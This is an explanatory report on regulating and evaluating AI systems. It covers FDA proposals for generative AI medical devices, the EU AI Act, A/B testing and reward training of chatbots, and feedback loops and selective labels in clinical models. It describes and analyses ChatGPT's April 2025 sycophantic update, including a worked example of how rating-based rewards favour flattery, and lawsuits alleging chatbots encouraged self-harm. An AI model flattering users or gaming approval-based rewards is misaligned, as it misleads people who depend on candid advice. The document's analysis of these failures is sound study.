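1. The software gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care.
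3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts on its own, for example by prescribing a drug.

The other axis describes the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash would be low on this axis, while advice about adjusting an insulin dose would be high. Functions that act with equal independence can have very different consequences. For example, software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

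A developer cannot lower a function's risk just by rewording its advice. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA notes that specific, personal advice can direct action even if it avoids words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A conversation can also begin with general information and end with instructions, so the FDA is considering how to judge whole conversations. It may treat functions for patients as riskier than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. For software that advises people whether to seek care, the FDA would count two kinds of error: sending too few people to hospital, which delays treatment, and sending too many, which causes anxiety and unnecessary care and makes people trust the advice less.

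In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), device regulation expert Adrienne Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks based on the probability and severity of harm. Lenz reasons that the more independently software acts, the less people oversee it and the more likely an error is to cause harm. The independence axis is therefore a rough stand-in for the chance that an error goes uncaught in the expected-harm formula. It could mislead regulators if clinicians supervise the software but tend to agree with it, as many mammogram readers did. Neither axis accounts for how many people use the software, so a regulator relying on the grid alone would treat a tool with a thousand users like one with ten million.

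### Benchmarks, then confirmation with patients

The FDA is considering a two-stage approach to testing generative AI devices before release, modeled on how doctors qualify. Doctors take exams and then work under supervision, but nobody tests them on every case they might meet. Generative AI devices can't be tested completely either, because the range of possible inputs is too wide. In both stages, the manufacturer would test the finished device, not just the general-purpose model inside it.

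The first stage is benchmarking, which tests the device on large sets of prepared cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten areas these tests could cover, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, giving consistent answers to reworded questions and working equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. The manufacturer would set the pass marks in advance, and experts independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model would score the answers. A language model could do the scoring if it met the same conditions. Benchmarks published online are weaker evidence because an AI model may have seen the answers during training.

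Benchmarking makes it cheap to test thousands of dangerous situations, as in the chest-pain example. It cannot show whether real patients describe their symptoms in the same way as the prepared cases, or what a clinician does with the answer. In the second stage, clinical confirmation, the manufacturer would therefore test the device in realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour:

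- running the device on records of past patients
- running it on live patients' data without showing the output to anyone who treats them (silent running, which the FDA calls "shadow deployment")
- having actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- running a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. The approach would depend on the device's intended use and risk.

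The amount of evidence needed would also depend on the standard the device has to meet. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the FDA suggests comparing many devices with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The panel is probably the stricter standard, since several doctors together would catch mistakes that one typical doctor makes. But a device that matched the median would be no worse for a patient who would otherwise see a typical doctor.

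The FDA has not set sample sizes. It asks how developers should choose them, and Lenz expects this to be the main difficulty. If clinicians judged 300 real conversations and found no dangerous answers, the rule of three would only rule out a rate above about 1 in 100, so a device with a million conversations a year could still give up to 10,000 dangerous answers.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring afterwards

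The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after release. The FDA says the manufacturer could do this by repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift. Manufacturers might also get advance approval for certain later changes.

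The hospital alert in the earlier example shows when such a trade would be worthwhile. Suppose the hospital group releases the alert immediately, monitors it for a year and withdraws it if the results are bad. If monitoring is as accurate as the one-year study, which is right 90% of the time, the group prevents about 52 harms over the five years, compared with 47 if it studies the alert for a year first. Monitoring prevents more harm because patients get the alert a year earlier, and on average the alert does slightly more good than harm.

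But if monitoring gives the right answer only 75% of the time, the total falls to 38. Immediate release and testing first break even when monitoring is right about 85% of the time. Immediate release also depends on the alert looking helpful from the start. If the group thought it equally likely to help or harm, testing first would be better even if monitoring were just as accurate. These figures are also averages, and they include a 30% chance that 30 patients are seriously harmed in the first year of an immediate release. Those patients would in effect be part of an experiment, probably without knowing it.

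The case for accepting less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards depends on how well the monitoring works and whether anyone acts on the results. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Both points are right, but Innolitics, whose clients would save money under such a policy, assumes that the failures will show up in monitoring. Benchmarks repeated after release have the same blind spots as before. Clinicians who review conversations can recognise a dangerous answer, but they often cannot tell what happened to the patient. The FDA also asks whether AI systems could do some of the monitoring, and it acknowledges that those systems would need testing too.

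It is also unclear how readily the FDA would accept data collected after release in place of evidence collected before it. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance allowed such data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency "has, in reality, been reluctant to adopt this trade-off".

### How lawyers, industry and clinicians replied

The deadline for comments was 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

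Lawyers mostly objected to what the FDA had left out. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not specify how much evidence a device would need at each position on the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Lenz thinks the FDA should first have explained how developers should specify what a device with such varied outputs must do, because they can't set a pass mark without a specification.

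The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and AI developers among other businesses, supported using two axes but wanted objective rules for placing a device on them. It worried that a small difference in how someone describes a device could greatly change the evidence required, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. This is a reasonable concern about any grid, since harm varies continuously. The Chamber also opposed treating every function for patients as riskier, arguing that a tool that collects information for a patient's next appointment is very different from one that tells the patient to change a dose today.

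Organisations that represent healthcare providers asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose. She said vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening".

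Device makers may resist doing more monitoring after release. In comments on an earlier FDA request, which MedTech Dive also covered, the trade group AdvaMed argued that "duplicative or prescriptive" new monitoring requirements for AI devices could undermine safety and innovation. AdvaMed might object less if its members could do less testing before release in return. But if the FDA relaxed the testing requirements and then failed to enforce the monitoring requirements, patients would be relying on weaker checks at both stages.

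The FDA has few past decisions on generative AI to guide it. It has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI. Innolitics disagrees and cites UpDoc, which uses a language model for a narrow function under clinical supervision and was cleared by the FDA in December 2025. But Innolitics also says that UpDoc follows a fixed protocol when it talks with patients, so it would be a weak precedent for a more independent system.

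### High-risk AI in the European Union

The European Union already has a law that ties developers' duties to risk. Its AI Act places certain systems in a high-risk class. An AI medical device belongs to this class if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, which covers most of them. Their makers will have to:

- manage risks throughout the product's life
- check that the data for training and testing are relevant and representative
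- keep technical documents and automatic logs
- explain the system's limits to its users
- make it possible for people to oversee the system
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Makers of clinical AI in the EU must pass a formal assessment before release and monitor the product afterwards. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* describes these duties as new additions to the EU's existing rules for medical devices.

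The duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, with different dates for different systems.

| Why the system is high-risk | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Its use is on a list in the Act (Annex III), such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| It is, or is a safety part of, a product that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I), such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

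For medical devices, the relevant date is therefore normally 2 August 2028, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms. The December 2027 date often given in summaries of the amendment applies to systems on the list. That list includes some healthcare uses, such as triage of emergency patients, so a hospital buying triage software should ask which route applies.

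MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, had asked lawmakers to apply the AI requirements through device law alone instead of through two parallel sets of rules. Lawmakers exempted industrial AI but not medical devices.

The Act's high-risk class is coarser than the FDA's grid, because a system is either in it or not. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no sample size or maximum error rate, so a manufacturer still has to decide which failures matter, how rare they must be and how many cases to test to show that they are rare enough. The postponement to August 2028 does not allow companies to sell these products untested, because EU device law still requires clinical evidence for them.

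## Improving a consumer product from what its users do

Developers usually improve a consumer product after release by repeating a cycle. They log what people do, look in the logs for signs of success or failure, and build a new version. They test this version on stored examples, try it on a small share of users, and then release it in stages. They watch the results and go back to the old version if the new one does badly.

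### Turning behaviour into signals

For each request, the log typically records what the user asked, what the software answered, which version was running and what the user did next. Some users rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Most don't, so developers also infer whether an answer worked from what users do next, such as repeating a song request. If Alexa transcribes many users' requests as "maj and dragons", and those users then ask for Imagine Dragons and let the music play, Amazon can have the software make that correction automatically, without paying anyone to label the recordings.

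These signals are easy to collect but ambiguous. A click on a search result may mean that the page was useful or that its title was misleading. If a search engine's results got worse, people would have to search more times per visit, and a developer who judged the product by the number of searches would think it had improved.

Companies therefore have to choose carefully which measures they use to judge a change. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, report that software at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft computes more than 1,000 measures for each experiment, but the companies judge the result by only one or a few. These should reflect the company's long-term goals and still respond within a short test. One example is how often people come back, since users who return more often probably find the product useful. Companies also need to clean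 their logs, because automated programs can generate much of the traffic, as they did for more than half of Bing's US web traffic.

### Turning ratings into a reward

With a chatbot, developers can use the signals to train the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the models in ChatGPT. It started with a model that had already learned from a large amount of text and trained it further on examples of ideal responses. It then used reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score, called the reward:

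1. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses.
2. The training software scores each response.
3. It adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

No user has rated these new responses, so developers usually train a second model on past ratings to predict how users would rate them. Predicted ratings are only part of the reward. OpenAI also considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

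Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to quit a job to sell an invention that has serious flaws. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main measure of quality and 0.4 on predicted user rating. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If predicted ratings make up 10% of the reward, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64, and training makes flattery more likely. The switch happens at about 29%, and a developer who doesn't test for flattery may not notice it.

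Before users see the new version, the developer tests it offline on stored prompts. OpenAI's offline tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's personality. The company also ran safety tests that could block a release, and experienced staff talked with each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks".

### Working through an A/B test

In an A/B test, the developer assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares what the two groups do. It works like a randomised trial, but the outcomes are usually clicks, ratings or purchases.

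Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2.0% of a chatbot's replies, and the developer hopes a new version will lower this to 1.9%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for clinical trials, a test comparing the two versions needs about 300,000 replies from each. If the developer sets aside a million replies a day for the test, it can collect the 600,000 in about 14 hours. The old version should get about 6,000 thumbs-down and the new one about 5,700. Chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 107, so the test would usually detect a difference of 300.

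This calculation assumes that the replies are independent, but one annoyed user may click thumbs-down ten times in an evening. If each user gets ten replies during the test, and ratings from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many replies. That is 570,000 for each version, which would take about 27 hours to collect.

Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, found the same problem in Google's data on the price advertisers pay per click. When they estimated the average price in each of 234 countries and treated every click as independent, they badly underestimated the uncertainty in the averages. Treating every search as independent helped, but their estimate of the uncertainty was still about 10% too small because the same person makes many searches.

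The correct calculation, which groups clicks by user, took too much computation to run routinely on Google's systems. Google approximated it by randomly reweighting the data 1,000 times, giving all clicks from the same user the same weight within each round, and measuring how much the average varied between rounds.

Fourteen hours may also be too short because people use a chatbot differently at night, at work and at weekends. Kohavi and colleagues usually base their final results on one to two weeks of data, even though their tests commonly include more than a million users.

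Large numbers of users also make it easier to spot a broken test. In one example from Kohavi and colleagues, the software should have split users equally but put 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. Chance would produce a difference that large only about twice in a million tests, so the system would reject the result. The new version might have crashed for the missing users before it could log anything, and counting only the remaining users would make it look better than it was.

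### Most changes do not help

Companies run these tests because their staff are poor at predicting which changes will work. At Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, about two-thirds of the ideas that staff thought worth building and testing failed to improve the measure they targeted. For search engines, which engineers had already improved for years, 80% to 90% failed. Staff also undervalue good ideas. A change to how Bing displayed ad titles, which staff had given low priority and which took only days to program, was worth more than $100 million a year.

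When most ideas fail, many apparent successes are false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, of which 100 are real improvements. With 80% power, it detects 80 of them. About 2.5% of the other 900 look like significant improvements by chance, which adds about 22 false successes. So about 22 of 102 successes, or 22%, are false. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports this calculation for success rates from several companies, and repeats it for tests that have only 20% power because they have too few users.

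| Company or product | Tested changes that helped | False successes at 80% power | False successes at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The success rates are rough because companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. Still, a company can substantially cut the share of false successes by repeating any test that gave a good result. This is easy for companies with many users. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, for example, typically rerun a surprising experiment with tens of millions of people.

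A small company often has too few users to test a change reliably. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors to the old version of a web page did what the site wanted, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one. The publisher announced a 337% improvement. The test would have needed about 42,000 visitors for each version to reliably detect even a 10% improvement, which would be large by industry standards. Kohavi and colleagues put the chance that the result was false at 63%, even assuming that a third of such changes work.

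### Releasing in stages

The first stage of a release is usually small enough to limit the damage from a serious fault. A company might give the new version to 1% of users, then 5%, then 10%. At the companies that Kohavi and colleagues describe, software produces the first results within about 15 minutes and automatically stops the experiment if an important measure gets much worse. If nothing has gone wrong after several hours, the software also widens the release automatically.

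Suppose a chatbot writes 100 million replies a day, and the developer puts 1% of them in a test, half written by the current version and half by a new one. A bug in the new version raises its thumbs-down rate from 2% to 10%. In the first 15 minutes, the new version writes about 5,200 replies and gets 520 thumbs-down instead of the expected 104. The software can stop the test after about 400 extra bad replies. If the developer had released the new version to everyone and noticed the bug a day later, there would have been eight million extra bad replies.

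The 15-minute check catches only large faults. It would miss a rise in thumbs-down from 2.0% to 2.1%, so the test continues for much longer. A fault can also affect only some users. Kohavi and colleagues describe how breaking results down by group can reveal that a feature doesn't work in an old web browser, even when the overall average looks fine.

### What the cycle depends on

The cycle needs many users, because most improvements are small and only a very large test can detect them. The three companies put each person in tens of experiments at once so that every test has enough users. The cycle also needs fast signals. A thumbs-down arrives within seconds, but to learn whether customers renew a yearly subscription, a company has to wait a year or rely on an early sign, such as their use of the product in the first week.

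Errors must also do little harm. If two-thirds or more of tested changes don't help, most people who try a new version get no benefit, and some get a worse product. This is acceptable when the worse product just has a less convenient menu, but it would be much harder to defend if the changes could injure people.

The company must be able to reverse a change quickly. It can change a website or a chatbot on its own servers several times a day, but a change to installed software such as Microsoft Office doesn't reach users until they update it. Finally, the company needs permission to use people's data and experiment on them. Consumer companies usually get this through terms of service that few users read. That kind of consent would not be enough for most experiments on patients.

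A consumer product may meet these conditions for most uses but not others. A chatbot gets a rating as quickly for advice about a serious personal problem as for a recipe, but the user may not know for months whether the advice was good.

### How ChatGPT became too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had followed most of the steps described above, and its own account shows how they failed.

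The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made sycophancy worse.

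The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process did not test for it. The company had good results but uneasy testers, and it decided to release the update.

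OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model to reduce this behaviour quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

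Including more users in OpenAI's A/B tests would probably not have helped. The tests looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, so they partly measured approval, which OpenAI had also partly trained the model to earn. A test ten times as large would have shown more precisely that users liked the new version, but not whether its answers were good for them. The cycle improves what the developer measures and can make other things worse.

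An offline test could have measured sycophancy directly, for example by giving the model pairs of prompts that describe the same plan, one from someone who loves it and one from someone who doubts it, and checking whether its assessment of the plan changes. Such a test costs little to run, but someone has to think of it first. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, ask volunteers to try some versions early, and block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B results were good.

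In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible but slow, because a one-week test can't measure how satisfied users will be after six months. Companies can release a change based on early signs and keep some users on the old version for longer to check whether those signs were right. Even long-term satisfaction is an imperfect measure, because someone can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that gives bad advice.

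OpenAI rolled back the update five days after releasing it, which is fast by the standards of medicine, and in that sense the cycle worked. But restoring the old model could not undo what people had done on the new one's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It did not report whether the update had harmed anyone.

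### Harms that ratings do not register

Ratings come from people who still use the product and know that something went wrong. They are a poor way to detect harm that happens later, outside the app, or to someone who is content with the conversation at the time.

Lawsuits against Character.AI describe harm of this kind. The company lets people chat with bots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. In 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, alleging that its platform was responsible for the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that other families then accused the company of exposing their children to sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle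 Teen Suicide Lawsuits* describes the case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who also died by suicide. According to the legal documents, the platform had no way to alert adults when users expressed thoughts of self-harm.

In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The settlements therefore do not establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

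Even so, the cases show what a developer could miss by relying on usage and ratings. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours each day looks like a very satisfied user. If that teenager becomes isolated, parents may notice, but they don't use the app and so can't rate it. If the teenager dies, the log shows only an inactive account, as it would if the teenager had lost interest.

Harms like these are also too rare for an ordinary A/B test. Suppose a new version raises the rate of a serious harm from one in 100,000 users to two in 100,000. The test would need about 2.4 million users in each group to detect the increase, even if the company learned of every case. If 20 million people used the new version, it would seriously harm 200 more of them than the old one would.

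The company needs other sources of information, such as reports from families and doctors, reviews of conversations by people trained to recognise a crisis, and pre-release tests using prompts that describe a crisis. These are slower and more expensive than counting clicks, and reviewing conversations intrudes on users' privacy.

After the lawsuits, Character.AI added messages that direct users to mental health resources, and in October 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, it announced that it would block under-18s from open-ended conversations with its bots. OpenAI had reversed the GPT-4o update within days because it could see the problem in what users wrote and reported. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and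 operational woes* (2026).

### When a product contaminates its own data

Like the sepsis alert, consumer products can create feedback loops. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives a simplified example. A search engine predicts which results are news, partly from how often people click on them, and displays the likely news results more prominently. People then click on those results more because they are prominent, which raises their predicted likelihood of being news, so the search engine displays them more prominently still.

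A loop can also form without the developer knowing. Chamandy and colleagues imagine a model that estimates whether a search is commercial, partly from how much advertisers pay for each click. The team that runs the ads learns about the model and starts to consider more ads for searches with high scores. More advertisers then compete for those searches, so the price per click rises, and so does the model's next score. If the first score was too high, the rising price appears to confirm it.

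Wager and colleagues detect such a loop by adding a small random number to each prediction before other systems use it. Because this noise is unrelated to anything else, today's predictions must be affecting tomorrow's if tomorrow's tend to be higher where today's noise was positive. Comparing the two days' predictions without added noise wouldn't reveal the loop, because they would be similar anyway. Developers could also switch the model off for a while, but other software may depend on it in ways that nobody fully understands.

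In the simplest case, the relationship is:

next prediction = prediction without feedback + β × (current prediction + noise)

Here β is the strength of the feedback. Developers know the noise they added, so they can estimate β by measuring how much the next prediction rises, on average, for each unit of noise. If adding 0.1 raises the next prediction by 0.03, β is 0.3. At that strength, a search that would score 10 without feedback scores 13 in the second round and 13.9 in the third, and settles at about 14.3. If β were 1 or more, the score would keep rising.

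The noise has to be small, or it will make the product worse, so the method needs a lot of data. The typical error in the estimate of β is about:

spread of the next predictions / (spread of the noise × √number of predictions)

If the predictions have a spread of 1 and the noise has a spread of 0.1, the error in the estimate of β is about 0.03 with 100,000 predictions, so a β of 0.3 would be obvious. With only 1,000 predictions, the error would be about 0.3, as large as β. Developers can reduce the error by first subtracting the part of tomorrow's prediction that they could have forecast from today's.

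Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions to find out how much noise to add. They used each week's estimate of the feedback to correct the next week's predictions. With little noise, the corrections were erratic. With a lot of noise, the early predictions were so poor that better estimates later in the year did not make up for them. A moderate amount worked best, but the right amount depends on how much harm a slightly wrong prediction does.

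Wager and colleagues also tried the method on about 100,000 records from a model running in a search engine. They added artificial feedback to half of these records, using rules that did not fit the method's assumptions, and the method still recovered the approximate shape of the feedback. This is encouraging, but finding an unknown loop in a live product would be stronger evidence. The method detects only feedback that affects the model's own predictions, so it would not reveal that a chatbot had gradually made its users more dependent on it unless that dependence changed what the model predicted.

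## Checking whether a clinical tool can learn from its own use

A hospital could in principle improve a clinical tool the way a search engine company improves its results. It would store each prediction, record what later happened to the patient, and use that outcome as a label to judge or retrain the model. Before relying on this, the developer should check when the true outcome becomes known, whether the hospital learns it for every patient, and whether using the tool changed it. If good labels are missing, the developer can check whether expert or AI reviewers could supply them. A tool that fails one of these checks may still help patients, but its records can make it look better or worse than it is.

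### When the true outcome arrives

Someone who asks for a song knows within seconds whether the right one is playing. A model's prediction of dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours can be checked against the outcome the same day. Checking a prediction of emergency hospital admission over the coming year takes a year, and checking a prediction of whether a cancer will return within five years takes five.

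The wait for patients' outcomes limits how often a developer can learn from a clinical tool's use. Suppose each round takes six months to enrol enough patients, plus the wait for their outcomes. In five years, the developer could complete three rounds if the outcome takes one year, and none if it takes five. A website that runs one-week tests could complete about 260 in the same period. The developer could retrain the clinical model more often, but the newest complete outcomes would always come from patients whom the tool scored at least one year earlier, or five years earlier for the longer outcome, and treatment may have changed since then.

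Harm also builds up during the wait. If a flaw makes a mammography tool miss two extra cancers a month, and those cancers take two years to cause symptoms, the tool will have missed about 48 by the time the first is discovered. A reliable early sign, such as a tumour shrinking on a scan, can shorten the wait.

Hospitals also lose track of patients when outcomes take a long time to appear. A hospital that wants to know who died within a year may have no record of what happened to patients who never came back. Some died, some moved away and some were well. Unless the hospital can link its records to a register of deaths, it will have outcomes mainly for people who kept needing care.

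### Whether the hospital learns every patient's outcome

Labels are selective when the true answer is known only for some cases, often because a clinician or the tool chose which cases to check. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists laboratory testing and diagnosis among the areas with this problem. If a hospital biopsies only the lumps that a tool flags, it will find the tool's false alarms but none of the cancers the tool missed, so the tool's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

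Selective labels can also make a good tool look bad. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen trained three models on Stanford patient records to predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. To spare patients needless blood draws, an alert would advise the doctor not to order a test when its result was highly predictable. But if the doctor agrees, nobody learns the result, so the cases the model predicts most confidently disappear from the records.

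The researchers simulated this by deleting the results of tests that an alert would have prevented. On the remaining results, a model's AUC could appear up to 20% lower than it really was. A hospital that saw such a drop might remove the model, even though its alerts were preventing tests as intended.

Suppose doctors plan to order 1,000 tests. The model predicts the results of 600 with high confidence and gets 95% of those right. It gets 60% of the other 400 right, so its true accuracy is 81%. If doctors cancel the 600 tests, the hospital gets results for only the other 400, and the model's accuracy appears to be 60%.

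Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of the alerts. If the software withholds 5%, doctors will order 30 of the 600 predictable tests as usual. Each of these 30 results represents 20 cases, so the hospital counts it 20 times. On average, the model will have predicted 28.5 of the 30 correctly, which counts as 570 correct predictions and brings the estimated accuracy back to 81%. The hospital has to leave out tests that doctors ordered despite an alert, because doctors may override alerts for reasons missing from the records.

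The corrected estimate is less precise. Chance typically shifts the number of correct predictions among the 30 by about 1.2, and counting each one 20 times turns this into an error of 2.4 percentage points. Withholding more alerts would reduce the error but cause more needless blood tests. Those tests do fairly little harm, so this remedy suits laboratory alerts well, but a hospital would find it much harder to justify withholding one in 20 sepsis alerts.

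The bias depends on which labels are missing. Corbin and colleagues also simulated a perfectly calibrated model with a true AUC of 0.84. The AUC appeared to be 0.68 when harder cases were more likely to have labels and 0.91 when easier cases were. When the outcome affected who had a label, the AUC stayed at 0.84, but the model wrongly appeared to overestimate or underestimate risk, which a hospital tracking only the AUC would not notice.

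Reweighting corrected all of these errors, but only because the researchers knew each case's chance of having a label. Hospitals usually have to estimate that chance. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. One obstacle is that doctors may never test certain kinds of patient, which leaves no results to reweight.

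### Whether the tool changed the outcome

A prompt and complete record can still be misleading if doctors acted on the predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The record now contains a high-risk prediction and no event, as it would after a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate the better the treatment works.

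Naive updating means retraining a model on such records as if its predictions had not affected treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when a developer does this repeatedly. In the paper's mathematical model, doctors see a risk score at the start of each period and intervene more when it is higher. At the end of the period, the developer fits a new score to the patients' original characteristics and eventual outcomes, ignoring what the doctors did in between. The new score then replaces the old one.

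Suppose a certain kind of patient has a 40% risk of a bad outcome without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone who scores above 20%.

| Year | Score that doctors see | Do they treat? | Patients with the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10% |

The developer retrains the model each year, so one year's outcome rate becomes the next year's score. The first score, 40%, is correct and leads doctors to treat these patients. Treatment lowers the rate to 10%, so the retrained model gives a score of 10% and doctors stop treating. The rate then returns to 40%, which means 300 more patients in every 1,000 have the bad outcome. The next score is 40% again, and the cycle repeats. Without retraining, the rate would have stayed at 10%.

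Real doctors rarely follow a cut-off so strictly. Liley and colleagues assume instead that treatment increases smoothly with the score. The new score is then a function of the old one:

next score = h(current score)

A higher score leads to more treatment and fewer bad outcomes, so h slopes downward. At exactly one score, h returns the same number, so the prediction is still correct after clinicians act on it. Liley and colleagues prove that whether successive scores settle depends on how strongly outcomes respond to the score. If the response is weak enough, they settle. If, near that point, raising the score by one percentage point lowers the next score by a point or more, they end up swinging between two values, unless the first score was exactly right.

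Suppose the share of these patients whom doctors treat is always twice the score, so a score of 40% leads them to treat 80%. Treatment still lowers each patient's risk from 40% to 10%, so the formula becomes:

next score = 40% − 0.6 × current score

The score starts at 40%. Repeated retraining changes it to 16%, 30%, 22% and 27%, and it eventually settles at 25%. At that score, doctors treat half of the patients, and 25% of all patients have the bad outcome. With the original score, doctors treated 80% of the patients and only 16% had the bad outcome, so retraining has made care worse. The developer might still think the model is finished, because the score now matches the rate in the records and further retraining does not change it.

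Liley and colleagues similarly show that a settled score does not generally lead to the best outcomes, though their evidence is a theorem and simulations rather than observations of hospitals. They assume that the developer uses only the latest data and ignores treatment, and that each new group of patients resembles the last. In practice, doctors might remember that these patients used to do badly, and an attentive developer would probably notice scores that swung from 40% to 10%. A smaller distortion would be harder to notice. In one of their examples, doctors learn from a score that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so they take patients off it. A new model that links the patients' original prescriptions to their later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger, and doctors who rely on it may start prescribing the drug again.

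Naive updating can also lead a developer to reject a better model. In one simulation, Liley and colleagues compared a crude two-level risk score with a more flexible statistical model. When nobody acted on the predictions, the average gap between predicted and true risk was 12.4 percentage points for the crude score and 5.6 for the flexible model. When simulated doctors acted on the crude score before the developer trained the flexible model to replace it, the flexible model's gap was 19.7 points. A hospital that compared 12.4 with 19.7 might go back to the crude score, even though the doctors' actions had made the flexible model worse.

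### Predictions that make themselves true

Liley and colleagues assume that doctors do more for patients at higher risk. Sometimes doctors do less, because a treatment is scarce, burdensome or seemingly futile. A wrong prediction of high risk can then look correct, because the patient does badly after receiving less care.

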